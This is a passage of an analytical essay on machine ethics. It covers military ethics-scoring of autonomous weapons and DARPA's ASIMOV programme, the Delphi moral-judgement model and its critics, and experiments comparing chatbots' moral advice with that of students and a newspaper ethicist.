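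The experiment was more useful than the vocabulary. The team wrote a simple program for a simulated four-rotor drone, which had to search an area and report military targets such as a mobile radar. They ran it in 215 configurations, varying the drone's direction of approach, how well the targets were hidden, and how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone was good at recognising vehicles and people and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders when it should have held back, even in the easier configurations. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

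A commander could use that advice because it identifies a specific failure under stated conditions. It would be just as helpful if the paper never used the word "ethical". The finding concerns one drone program, which the researchers had written themselves and ran in a simulator.

In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), Akay, Tolley and Abbass study how to combine several ethical measurements into one number. The three are from the University of New South Wales and had some funding from the US Defense Department. They make the very large assumption that good measures of ethical attributes such as proportionality already exist, and ask how much weight each attribute should have when a computer is running thousands of simulations with no time to consult a person.

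Their answer is to give less weight to measures that hardly vary, because these do little to separate the options. If casualties are high in every scenario, they "contribute less to the decision". This makes sense for choosing among attacks that would all kill about the same number of people. But it gives the wrong answer to the question Sharkey thought was hardest, whether to attack at all, because uniformly high casualties are a strong reason not to.

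They illustrate the method with two invented scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. The first averages 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10. If w is the weight on protecting forces, the totals are:

Scenario 1 = 15w + 4(1 − w)

Scenario 2 = 8w + 10(1 − w)

The first scenario has the higher total when w is above about 0.46. A formula based only on variation sets w at 0.54, so the weapon looks better suited to the first scenario. Another formula compares the variation with what a human expert expected and sets w at 0.07, which reverses the ranking. This second formula gives most weight to whichever measure departs furthest from the expert's expectations. Proportionality gets most of the weight here for that reason, not because the expert thought it mattered far more.

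Akay and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that human judgement matters, and they leave the final choice to a commander. The reversal also shows that the choice of formula, which seems technical, can decide the ranking. A commander who saw only the final ranking wouldn't know that another reasonable-looking formula had put the other scenario first.

### Who supplied the words

Researchers may have adopted the language of moral competence to win money from military funders who were already asking for it, rather than persuading the military with their own promises of moral machines.

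Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied 7,187 documents from US defence grant calls issued between 2007 and 2023. One of the three series they read closely was the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, which paid for the Navy's moral competence project. Through it, the military requests proposals each year on topics it considers a priority. They found that the calls encourage academics to think about problems as the Pentagon does, and that the Pentagon's priorities also draw on what laboratories say they can offer. They call this "mutual enlistment".

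They also noticed a recurring argument, which they named "one small problem". A call praises the progress of some military technology, mentions a remaining difficulty, and presents it as a reason to spend more. Bello's case for the Navy grant has this form, with ethics as the remaining difficulty. So does the ASIMOV call, which describes advances in autonomy as "breathtaking" and then notes that nobody can measure their ethics objectively. Funders can argue like this without believing that machines are moral, and the argument works better if machines aren't moral yet.

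I can't tell from the published wording on the Navy grant which side influenced the other, so I cautiously conclude that both contributed.

Malle's group had already developed a theory of blame that it wanted to turn into software. Bello's talk had the same title as Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*. Recurring phrases like this show that funders and academics were reading or hearing each other, but they don't show who persuaded whom.

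With ASIMOV, the funder's language clearly came first. DARPA published the terms "ethical difficulty" and "autonomy readiness levels" in January 2024, and its contractors later used its language in their announcements and papers. In Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, for instance, the project's leader, Deane-Peter Baker, promises to evaluate the "ethical readiness of particular systems for the battlefield". DARPA had supplied most of that phrase, so the university was not mainly responsible for the overclaim.

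### What a buyer could do with a score

DARPA hoped its work would eventually inform how the Pentagon designs, tests and buys AI. It compared the future readiness levels to the National Electrical Code, the American rules for safe wiring, and argued that such standards would be critical to "wider acceptance of autonomy". People accept an electrical code because inspectors know what dangerous wiring looks like and fires reveal their mistakes. Buyers would have little reason to rely on a readiness level for ethics until it had a similar record of predicting how weapons behave outside the simulator.

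DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes the programme's aims but gives no results. If DARPA took up the optional second year, CoVar's contract, awarded in October 2024, would have run until about October 2026.

Language models raise the same problem for military buyers, who may want them to advise commanders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) proposes tests of how such models behave in military decisions and calls them "a necessary, though insufficient, step" towards responsible use. Tests can expose a model's biases and help to train the people who work with it, but they can't determine who is responsible for an attack or reveal everything a model will do in a real war.

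The Pentagon's spending on autonomy is growing much faster than its spending on ethical tests is ever likely to grow. The proposal for 2027 would raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Working Group, the Pentagon's lead office for drone warfare, from $226 million to $54 billion (Defense One, 2026). The proposed budget is more than 2,400 times the $22 million planned for ASIMOV in 2025. Testing costs less than buying drones, so the ratio doesn't prove neglect, but it makes it hard to argue that moral competence is what attracts the money.

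Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch reported in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026, and took the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Human Rights Watch campaigns against such weapons, and one rejected contract term can't establish how the Pentagon will treat every other safeguard. The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with the software, so a higher score on a test of moral reasoning would not have resolved it.

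## Predicting people's moral verdicts: the Delphi system

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a program designed to predict people's moral judgements rather than collect them, as the Moral Machine had. A visitor to the website typed a few words, such as "mowing the lawn late at night", and Delphi returned a short verdict, such as "It's rude". If the visitor added "if you live in the middle of nowhere", the verdict became "It's okay". Delphi returned a verdict on almost anything people typed, whereas the Andersons' robot and Arkin's governor each dealt with a handful of situations that their designers had chosen.

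### A collection of 1.7 million judgements

In *Delphi*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) argued that a few general rules could never cover everyday life, because even "thou shalt not kill" has exceptions, such as killing in self-defence or killing a mosquito. They wanted a machine to learn from examples instead, so they combined five existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank.

The largest of the five, Social Chemistry, took its situations from two Reddit forums (one where people ask whether they behaved badly, and one for confessions), a set of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do short tasks online, then wrote "rules of thumb" about these situations, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". The other four datasets contained clear-cut examples of good and bad behaviour, stories with a moral and an immoral ending, social media posts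 that might be offensive, and pairs of actions with a verdict on which was worse.

The Norm Bank has 1,670,620 entries, about 87% of them from Social Chemistry. Jiang and colleagues described these as 1.7 million examples of people's ethical judgements, but many are rewordings of the same judgement. One rule of thumb could produce six entries: the action, the action as a question, each of these with the situation added, a statement to agree with, and its opposite to disagree with. This turned Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules into about 1.45 million entries. The rewording helps a program cope with different phrasing but adds no human judgements.

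The team started from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Earlier training on questions about everyday common sense had turned it into a model called Unicorn. Training Unicorn on the Norm Bank took about three days. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, who criticised the project, gave the usual formula for this kind of training:

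loss = −Σ log p(judgement | situation)

Here p is the probability that the program assigns to the judgement a person gave, and training is meant to minimize the total loss. The loss is low when the program predicts people's judgements well, whether or not those judgements are right.

### What the accuracy figure measured

The paper's abstract gave Delphi's accuracy as 92.1%, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. To get Delphi's figure, the researchers showed each verdict in a sample to three workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked whether it was plausible. They counted a verdict as correct if at least two of the three accepted it. The score therefore measured Delphi's agreement with small groups of crowdworkers.

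The second figure came from a different test:

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | GPT-3 with no examples | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label as good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| Label as bad or not bad | 94.5% | 68.9% | 52.3% | 66.1% |
| Written verdict, rated by crowdworkers | 92.1% | 83.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Choose the more acceptable of two actions | 77.8% | 52.6% | 55.0% | 51.8% |

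The abstract compared Delphi's 92.1% in the third row with GPT-3's 52.3% in the second, a gap of about 40 points. On written verdicts, Delphi led by about 8 points, which readers could work out from the 83.9% in the paper's introduction. GPT-3's 52.3% was also lower than the score from always giving the most common label, so it may reflect trouble with the task's format as much as ignorance of morality.

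Jiang and colleagues also collected 2,160 deliberately tricky questions from crowdworkers and early users. On these, Delphi's score for written verdicts fell to 80.6%, and GPT-3 scored 75.8%.

Delphi was still an advance in prediction. For a later version of the preprint, the team wrote 259 situations by hand, adding or changing the context step by step. Delphi got 88.7% of them right, while GPT-3 got at most 75.4%. Delphi could distinguish killing a bear to save a child from killing one to please a child, which a program that had only memorised "killing is wrong" could not have done.

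### What people judge and what is right

Descriptive ethics studies what people judge to be right or wrong, while normative ethics studies what is right or wrong. These can differ, since most people in a country may condemn something harmless or accept something cruel. Jiang and colleagues trained and tested Delphi only on people's judgments. They called their approach descriptive, denied making any claim about moral absolutes and wrote that nobody should use the model for moral advice.

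Yet they opened the same paper by asking what it would take to "teach a machine to behave ethically". They described the Norm Bank as a repository of knowledge about "what is right and wrong" and credited Delphi with "strong moral reasoning capabilities".

The Delphi researchers' definitions made it easy to slip from describing people's moral judgments to prescribing behavior. They contrasted descriptive ethics with "prescriptive" ethics, by which they meant general axioms detached from particular situations. But this contrast is between cases and rules, and a judgment about a single case can still be prescriptive. For example, "You shouldn't run the blender at 5am" tells somebody what to do. Researchers who believe that avoiding general rules keeps their work descriptive can therefore build a system that routinely issues prescriptions.

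The website had the same problem, because it displayed "It's rude" when the evidence supported only "most of our annotators would probably call this rude". In its December newsletter, the institute (AI2, 2021) announced "a first step toward machine morality" and a model capable of suggesting moral judgements about "any situation a user describes". By then the website carried a warning against using Delphi for advice.

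The name "Delphi" was unhelpful because it evoked the oracle that the ancient Greeks consulted for guidance. McDermott would probably have preferred a name like "annotator agreement predictor", under which the 92.1% result would have been just as good.

Some journalists repeated the larger claim. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reported the match correctly, but the examples included ordinary acts such as mowing a lawn, which few people would call a moral dilemma. The researchers who built one of the five datasets had also deliberately left out divisive topics such as mercy killing. Nautilus reported that scientists had taught Delphi "to make moral pronouncements", which fairly describes its output.

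### The public tries it

Delphi received millions of inputs in its first few weeks, according to AI2, whose newsletter dates the launch to November rather than October. The volume shows that people were very curious about Delphi, but not necessarily that they trusted it, because many were trying to make it fail.

Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice, But It Turned Out Super Racist* (2021) reported that Delphi returned "It's okay" when asked about a white man walking towards you at night, but a racist answer when asked about a black man. The reporter also found that rewording a question could produce almost any verdict. For example, Delphi's verdict on playing loud music at 3am while a roommate had an early shift changed to acceptable when the question included "as long as it makes you happy".

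Other users got Delphi to label genocide as acceptable by adding a benefit, such as saving people. It also labelled mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong. In both cases a single phrase seems to have outweighed the rest of the sentence. Jiang and colleagues had already reported some failures, such as Delphi labelling it rude to run a blender at three in the afternoon as well as at three in the morning. They had also warned that it could be biased against marginalised groups.

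Within days, the institute added a disclaimer to the website, and soon afterwards it made visitors tick three boxes to accept terms and conditions. It removed a tool for comparing two actions, which had produced some of the most bigoted results. In one new disclaimer, the institute described Delphi's answers as guesses at what an average American might think, so the descriptive claim was now where users would see it. By version 1.0.4, Delphi no longer gave its earlier verdict on potatoes, but the terms still included a warning that it could produce offensive statements.

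Liwei Jiang, the paper's first author, told Futurism that Delphi was a research prototype and "not built to give people advice". Jiang added that the team wanted to highlight the wide gap between human and machine moral reasoning. The paper mentions that gap, but a reader of its abstract would have noticed Delphi's accuracy first. Brett Karlan, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, praised the team for cataloguing Delphi's biases but doubted that disclaimers would help much, because people who know little about AI would see "Delphi says X" and assume the statement had moral authority.

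The New York Times, the Guardian and the Verge also covered Delphi. Anyone who read about it could test the claim in a few seconds, unlike readers of the stories about Arkin's governor, who had no access to the drone simulation.

### Unsafe at any accuracy

Talat, Blix and colleagues published their first response, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, in November 2021. In the 2022 conference version, they widened the argument to all programs that generate moral judgements from text, and called these programs "unsafe at any accuracy". They thought the task itself was a mistake, so higher scores would not help.

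Their criticism is partly about the data. Delphi returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral, and "indefensible" for cleaning a toilet with a national flag, which is at least partly a political opinion. The Delphi team later defended mixing morals with manners in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of their paper in Nature Machine Intelligence, citing recent work in psychology that finds no coherent boundary between moral rules and social conventions. That is a reasonable answer about loud blenders, but it doesn't cover the soy milk example, because an allergy is neither a moral rule nor a convention.

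Short descriptions also leave out a lot. One of Delphi's own examples, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", could mean that the cheeseburger was the weapon or that the victim was holding it. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. The Norm Bank may therefore be a good record of what people say about a sentence but a poorer guide to what they would think in the situation it describes.

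Talat and colleagues' central argument is that Delphi could never have been purely descriptive. A moral judgement tells people how things ought to be, so a program that generates moral judgements is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. "Descriptive models do not require textbooks," they wrote, "and do not make decisions." The argument holds for the Delphi website, but not for every program that predicts moral judgements. A polling firm can predict how voters will answer a moral question without endorsing the answer. Talat and colleagues partly concede this by allowing that a good enough collection of judgements might help researchers describe a population's views, if it did as well as surveys and other existing methods.

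They also object to treating the average opinion as the right one. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be very close, and a scale can confirm it, but no comparable measurement can confirm a moral judgement. Majorities in some parts of Europe hold hostile views about Roma people, and a program trained on their opinions could return those views as verdicts. Societies came to reject slavery through argument and dissent, but users can't argue with Delphi or ask for its reasons. These are strong reasons not to treat Delphi as an authority, but they don't count against using it to forecast present opinion, since a forecast that left out the prejudice would be inaccurate.

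Talat and colleagues then ask who would be accountable for a bad verdict. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw an opinion, but once it is in the training data, it contributes to verdicts on situations the crowdworker has never heard of, and no particular person holds the resulting view. If a company used such verdicts in an automated decision, someone harmed by it might have a legal right to challenge it but would struggle to find anyone to argue with.

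They blame some of this confusion on vocabulary. The 2021 paper credits Delphi with "cultural awareness" and an ability to "reason about equity and inclusion". They point out that nobody says "we empowered this elevator with the ability to ascend". They would rather build safety into machines directly. A seat belt protects passengers without understanding ethics, just as Sharkey's thermostat keeps residents warm.

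### The missing philosophers

Colin Allen, the philosopher who had defended the phrase "artificial moral agents", also criticised Delphi. In an article for the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, he and Karlan complained that the institute had initially billed Delphi as a "moral machine". They described its verdicts as a statistical blend of crowdworkers' opinions about similarly worded situations. Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful.

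In a blog post, the Delphi researchers conceded that they had made mistakes and said they were surprised by how hard people had tried to expose the system's limitations. Allen and Karlan did not find this a good excuse. They thought the team should have expected trouble, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within 24 hours because of its racist and sexist tweets. They worried most about ordinary users, who might not look for Delphi's flaws and so might take it seriously.

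Their more serious complaint was about the scholarship of Jiang and colleagues, who had dismissed applying ethical theories to complex situations as "arbitrary and simplistic" and had chosen a "bottom-up" method, learning from examples, over a "top-down" one, applying principles. Philosophers had been using those terms for machine morality for two decades, and Allen and Wallach had argued in *Moral Machines* that a useful system would have to combine the two methods.

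In the transcript of a Carnegie Council podcast, Allen said the researchers had not been clear about their objectives. He had also typed a description of a project like theirs into Delphi and quickly got the verdict that it was unacceptable. This is weak evidence against the project, since rewording the description could produce almost any verdict. Wallach, one of the hosts, mistakenly introduces Delphi as the work of a team at OpenAI. It came from the Allen Institute for AI, which has no connection with Colin Allen.

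The revised paper answers the complaint about scholarship. Its authors include a philosopher, Regina Rini, and it traces the method to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's judgements. Rawls later argued that ethical theory must "work from both ends", with principles correcting judgements as well as the reverse. Jiang and colleagues accordingly built a hybrid, Delphi-Hybrid, which works in four steps:

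1. It rephrases a situation and breaks it into parts, so that "shooting a bear to save your child" yields "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. It gets Delphi's verdict on each version and part, and adds verdicts from coded rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".
3. It marks the verdicts that logically conflict.
4. It searches for the most consistent set of verdicts and derives a final answer from that.

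The hybrid's final answer to "mass genocide for greater good" is negative. Its accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on morally charged questions that users had designed to trip up Delphi, and 2.0% lower on the Norm Bank. The hybrid also lets people trace a verdict to its source, as Arkin's governor did. But somebody has to choose its ten principles, and the researchers had preferred learning from examples partly because it reduced the influence of their own values.

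### What changed by 2025

The revised paper's basic claim is much narrower. In 2021 the team asked how to teach a machine to behave ethically. In 2025 they presented a system "trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants", and specified that most of the judgements came from educated white crowdworkers. They had earlier called the judgements diverse, while acknowledging the focus on English-speaking American culture. They now said that they were releasing the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its contents, and that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday ethical decisions. This wording allows that a successor might be ready, a question the team leaves to theorists and society.

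The researchers kept some of the old vocabulary. They still call the Norm Bank a "moral textbook", and one section is headed "Emergent moral capabilities of Delphi". In the preprint's later version, they had called these capabilities a "moral sense".

The project also mixed the descriptive question of what people believe with the normative question of what is right. To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, producing sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement by Delphi as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall and about 6% for sentences about people's wealth or class. When the sentences said "should have the right" instead, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. This is a sensible test for a system that people might use, but it compares Delphi with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than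 with what annotators believe, so a system that perfectly predicted the views of a prejudiced population would fail it.

The team also used the public's attacks to improve Delphi. They took 78,131 questions from the website, many about race, gender and other identities, had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers, and trained a new model, Delphi+. Delphi+ failed on 0.7% of the human rights sentences.

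Some of the comparisons with other models remained misleading. The revised paper reports that Delphi led GPT-3 by 16.1% on the 259 handwritten situations, but this compares Delphi with the weaker of GPT-3's two runs. Its lead over the better run was 13.3 points. On the Norm Bank, Delphi scored 92.8% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues inferred from this that ordinary language models have a "limited inherent moral sense" and need explicit moral textbooks. But Delphi had trained on nearly 1.4 million examples of the task, while GPT-4 had seen none. GPT-3, an older and weaker model, scored 82.8% after seeing 30 examples. Much of Delphi's advantage may have come from learning how these annotators tended to answer.

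Delphi, which turned one short description into another, is now outdated. Current language models can work through a long account of a quarrel, ask about missing facts and explain their verdicts. Talat and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody yet knew whether any neural network could handle the ambiguities of ordinary language. Today's models can usually explain both readings of the cheeseburger sentence. Whether their explanations reflect sound moral reasoning is a separate question for later tests, since Delphi's mistakes with potatoes and genocide are not evidence about current models either way.

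The main prediction of Jiang and colleagues' 2021 paper, that machine ethics would require a detailed textbook of moral judgements written for machines, has not held up well either. Companies have since trained general-purpose models on vast amounts of ordinary text, and then on people's ratings of their answers and on written principles. These models discuss moral questions far better than Delphi did, although their training does not centre on a collection like the Norm Bank.

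## Chatbots judged as moral experts, and what the public expects

Psychologists have tested the moral advice of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT mainly by asking people what they think of it. In three well-publicised projects, people rated a chatbot's answers at least as highly as a human's. Journalists and some of the researchers took this as a sign that chatbots were becoming moral experts.

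### Students against GPT-4

In a Turing test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen and his co-authors pointed out that a machine could fail a moral version of the test because its answers were too good. They suggested a comparative version, in which judges decide whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

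Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. For the human answers, 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best student answer about each act with GPT-4's first answer. They showed the ten pairs to 286 American adults, without mentioning a computer, and asked which answer in each pair was more intelligent, fairer, more trustworthy and so on.

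A participant's overall score could run from −10, if GPT-4 won every comparison, to +10, if the students did. The median was −1.4, so the typical participant favoured GPT-4 in only one or two more pairs out of ten than the students. Aharoni and colleagues nevertheless reported a large effect, which matches the usual formula for this kind of test:

r = z ÷ √n = 10.88 ÷ √286 ≈ 0.64

Here n is the number of participants, and z grows as more of them favour the same side. The result therefore shows that most participants favoured GPT-4, but not that they favoured it strongly. GPT-4's biggest lead was on intelligence, with a median of −3, and it had no lead on compassion.

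The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80% of them were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the ordinary version of the test. Many cited word choice and length as clues. GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 405 characters against the students' 324. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the high ratings to style.

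In their abstract, Aharoni and colleagues wrote that people rated the AI's moral reasoning "as superior in quality to humans'". They also warned that people might accept harmful guidance uncritically, and that chatbots might produce convincing "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as persuasion without regard for the truth. Neuroscience News ran the headline *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, which omitted that the finding rested on people's ratings. The raters had compared explanations of why acts such as armed robbery are wrong, so neither the AI nor the humans had much chance to reach a better verdict. The Psychologist covered the experiment more carefully, suggesting that models trained mainly on Western writing would tend to give widely accepted answers, which people may find more persuasive.

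### A newspaper's ethicist

Because first-year philosophy students are not moral experts, two other teams compared chatbots with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column.

Danica Dillion and Kurt Gray of the University of North Carolina worked with two researchers from the Allen Institute for AI, which had built Delphi. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than his, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which may explain part of its lead. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 501 American adults rated an older model's moral explanations slightly above those of other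 participants.

The large claim here came from the researchers, who wrote in their preprint's title that GPT-4o "Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance". They also wrote that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Scientific American quoted that line in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, a headline that was more accurate than the preprint's title because it included the word "seem". The Decoder's headline described the one columnist as "human experts". Neither article gave the size of GPT-4o's lead over Appiah, so readers couldn't tell whether the win was narrow.

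*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, had already compared Appiah with GPT-4. The journal article *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) combined the earlier paper's data from autumn 2023 with a new experiment. The news stories of July 2026 therefore rested partly on a model more than three years old.

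The Wharton team used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release, and criticised Dillion's team for using some columns that might have been in GPT-4o's training data. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to reduce the effect of differences in style. The participants, who did not know who had written the advice, were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 17 ethics experts (academics and clergy).

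Some participants rated the usefulness of a single piece of advice from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (d = 0.08, where 0.2 usually counts as small), a gap that could easily be chance. The others saw both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's 57% of the time overall (59.6% among the online participants, 55.5% among the experts and 51.3% among the students). When the team analysed each group separately, only the online participants showed a clear preference. Only 11 experts made these choices, so the team's margin of error for how often experts choose GPT-4 runs from about a third to three-quarters of the time.

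The new experiment divided 642 people into three groups:

| What people saw | What the researchers asked | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT? | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with their sources | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, without their sources | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

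The 27.4% and 46.8% figures come from different people answering different questions, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their minds. Someone can want to talk to a human and still find ChatGPT's paragraph more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this "framing shift" may explain some of the rise. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same advice, so the gap of about 7 points between them is a fair measure of how much the AI label put people off.

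Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, blurred these distinctions. It reported that people who saw both pieces of advice "could not tell the difference between the AI and human responses", but the researchers had asked them which advice was more useful, not which was human. An even split can also occur when people each see a clear difference but disagree about which advice is better. The publication also reported that people who were "initially resistant" to a chatbot's advice "became more accepting", although the researchers had never questioned the same person before and after. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* repeated the second claim in July. By August, the headline of a repost, ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026), presented the result as a finding about detecting AI advice.

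Christian Terwiesch himself made the largest claim, telling Knowledge at Wharton that everyone now had access to "the highest quality ethical advice". He also said he had stopped reading Appiah's column.

### What a high rating shows

Early in their article, Meincke and colleagues define the quality of advice as its perceived usefulness, or as people's preference for it. In the discussion, they often drop the word "perceived" and write that AI "can produce high-quality ethical reasoning". Their experiments support the claim about perceived quality, but the broader claim would also require some reason to think that the advice people find useful is good.

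People may like advice because it is wise or because it is well written, and a rating doesn't show which. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade you that the advice is good. In an email to the Wharton team, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found in its training. Such advice would please many readers, but as Delphi's critics had pointed out, the average opinion can be wrong.

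The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the raters because Appiah may have thought long and hard about an answer that someone reading quickly for a small fee finds hard to accept. Marcus thought it wrongheaded to assume that the average judgement of such readers was more reliable than Appiah's. The Wharton team's use of an expert panel partly addresses this objection, but the panel was very small.

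But fluent prose alone did not win over the Wharton participants. On four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had seen the AI's advice chose the AI less often than people who had seen no advice. One of these dilemmas was about moving unattended beach gear, and another was about paying to enter a Confederate historical site. In these cases Appiah had told the reader what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

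A better way to separate appeal from quality is to study contradictory advice, which can't all be right. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl collected such advice two weeks after ChatGPT's release by asking it, in various wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They kept three answers in favour and three against, and showed one to each participant in an experiment on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, the participant could divert it onto a track where it would kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it was to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

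People found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice that argued for it than after reading advice against it, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Telling them the advice came from ChatGPT made almost no difference. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without any advice. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who correctly remembered both the advice and its source, so the effect on less attentive readers may be smaller.

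GPT-4o, the model that Dillion's raters preferred to Appiah, has the same weakness. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked it 1,000 times whether to divert the trolley. It answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time. Another 26.1% of its answers discussed the difficulty without giving a clear verdict, and the rest were refusals. If two people ask it independently, the chance that one gets a yes and the other a no is:

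2 × 0.415 × 0.307 ≈ 0.25

Philosophers disagree about the trolley problem, so an adviser can reasonably be undecided. But an undecided adviser should usually admit it, and more than 70% of GPT-4o's answers gave a definite verdict. A person who rates a single answer can't tell that the model is undecided. GPT-4o was far more consistent on the bridge version, where it never advised pushing the stranger. Another model, o1-mini, told the researchers to divert the trolley 99.2% of the time, but that consistency doesn't show that its advice is right.

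### The same test for human advisers

Defenders of these experiments can reply that we often judge human advice the same way. Appiah's readers have no answer key, so they decide whether his advice sounds sensible. Few of them will ever ask him the same question twice to see whether his answer changes.

Some evidence supports this reply. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, participants were no more likely to accept a chatbot's moral advice when it came with reasons. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, so indifference to reasons is not limited to advice from machines. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), a philosophical article, goes further and argues that passing a test of behaviour is sufficient evidence that an AI can act morally. On that view, it would be unfair to demand more of a chatbot that behaved as well as a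 good person.

The reply succeeds against anyone who would dismiss the ratings merely because a machine produced the advice, since hiding the source removes both Appiah's prestige and people's prejudice against computers. If GPT-4's advice had been cruel or foolish, a panel of ethics professors and clergy would probably have noticed, so the ratings are good evidence against the underclaim that chatbots generally give bad moral advice.

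People's ratings of a chatbot's moral advice are limited evidence of its expertise. If people also judge columnists by how their advice sounds, a columnist's popularity is poor evidence of expertise too. But the case for calling Appiah an expert includes his published philosophical arguments, which other philosophers can examine and criticise. Ten short answers or 20 pieces of advice, with no follow-up questions, are much less to go on, so we need other kinds of test to find out whether a model reasons well.

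### Google DeepMind's moral Turing test

Aharoni's participants rated the answers before learning that a computer was involved. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people to judge the source and the answer together. Crystal Qian works at Google DeepMind, and the other two authors work at universities in Geneva and Paris.

They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two versions of GPT-3.5, running each model 30 times. Some scenarios had no moral stakes. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting the trolley, or personal ones, such as pushing the stranger. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification. Then 230 new participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They earned five cents for every correct guess.

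Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one, against 50% by chance. The newer model was easier to spot partly because it was pedantic and tended to repeat the question's wording. When the researchers had a model shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors, accuracy on the personal dilemmas fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Both models date from before GPT-4, so we can infer little from these figures about how easily people would recognise a current one.

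When Garcia and colleagues sorted the answers by their real source, people agreed more with the human answers in scenarios with no moral stakes (d = 0.58) and more with the AI answers on personal dilemmas (d = 0.49). The second result came mainly from the newer model, and there was no clear difference on impersonal dilemmas. When they sorted the same answers by who participants thought had written them, people agreed less with the answers they attributed to AI in all three kinds of scenario, with effects from 0.31 to 0.67. People often agreed with an AI's answer to a hard dilemma while believing a human had written it.

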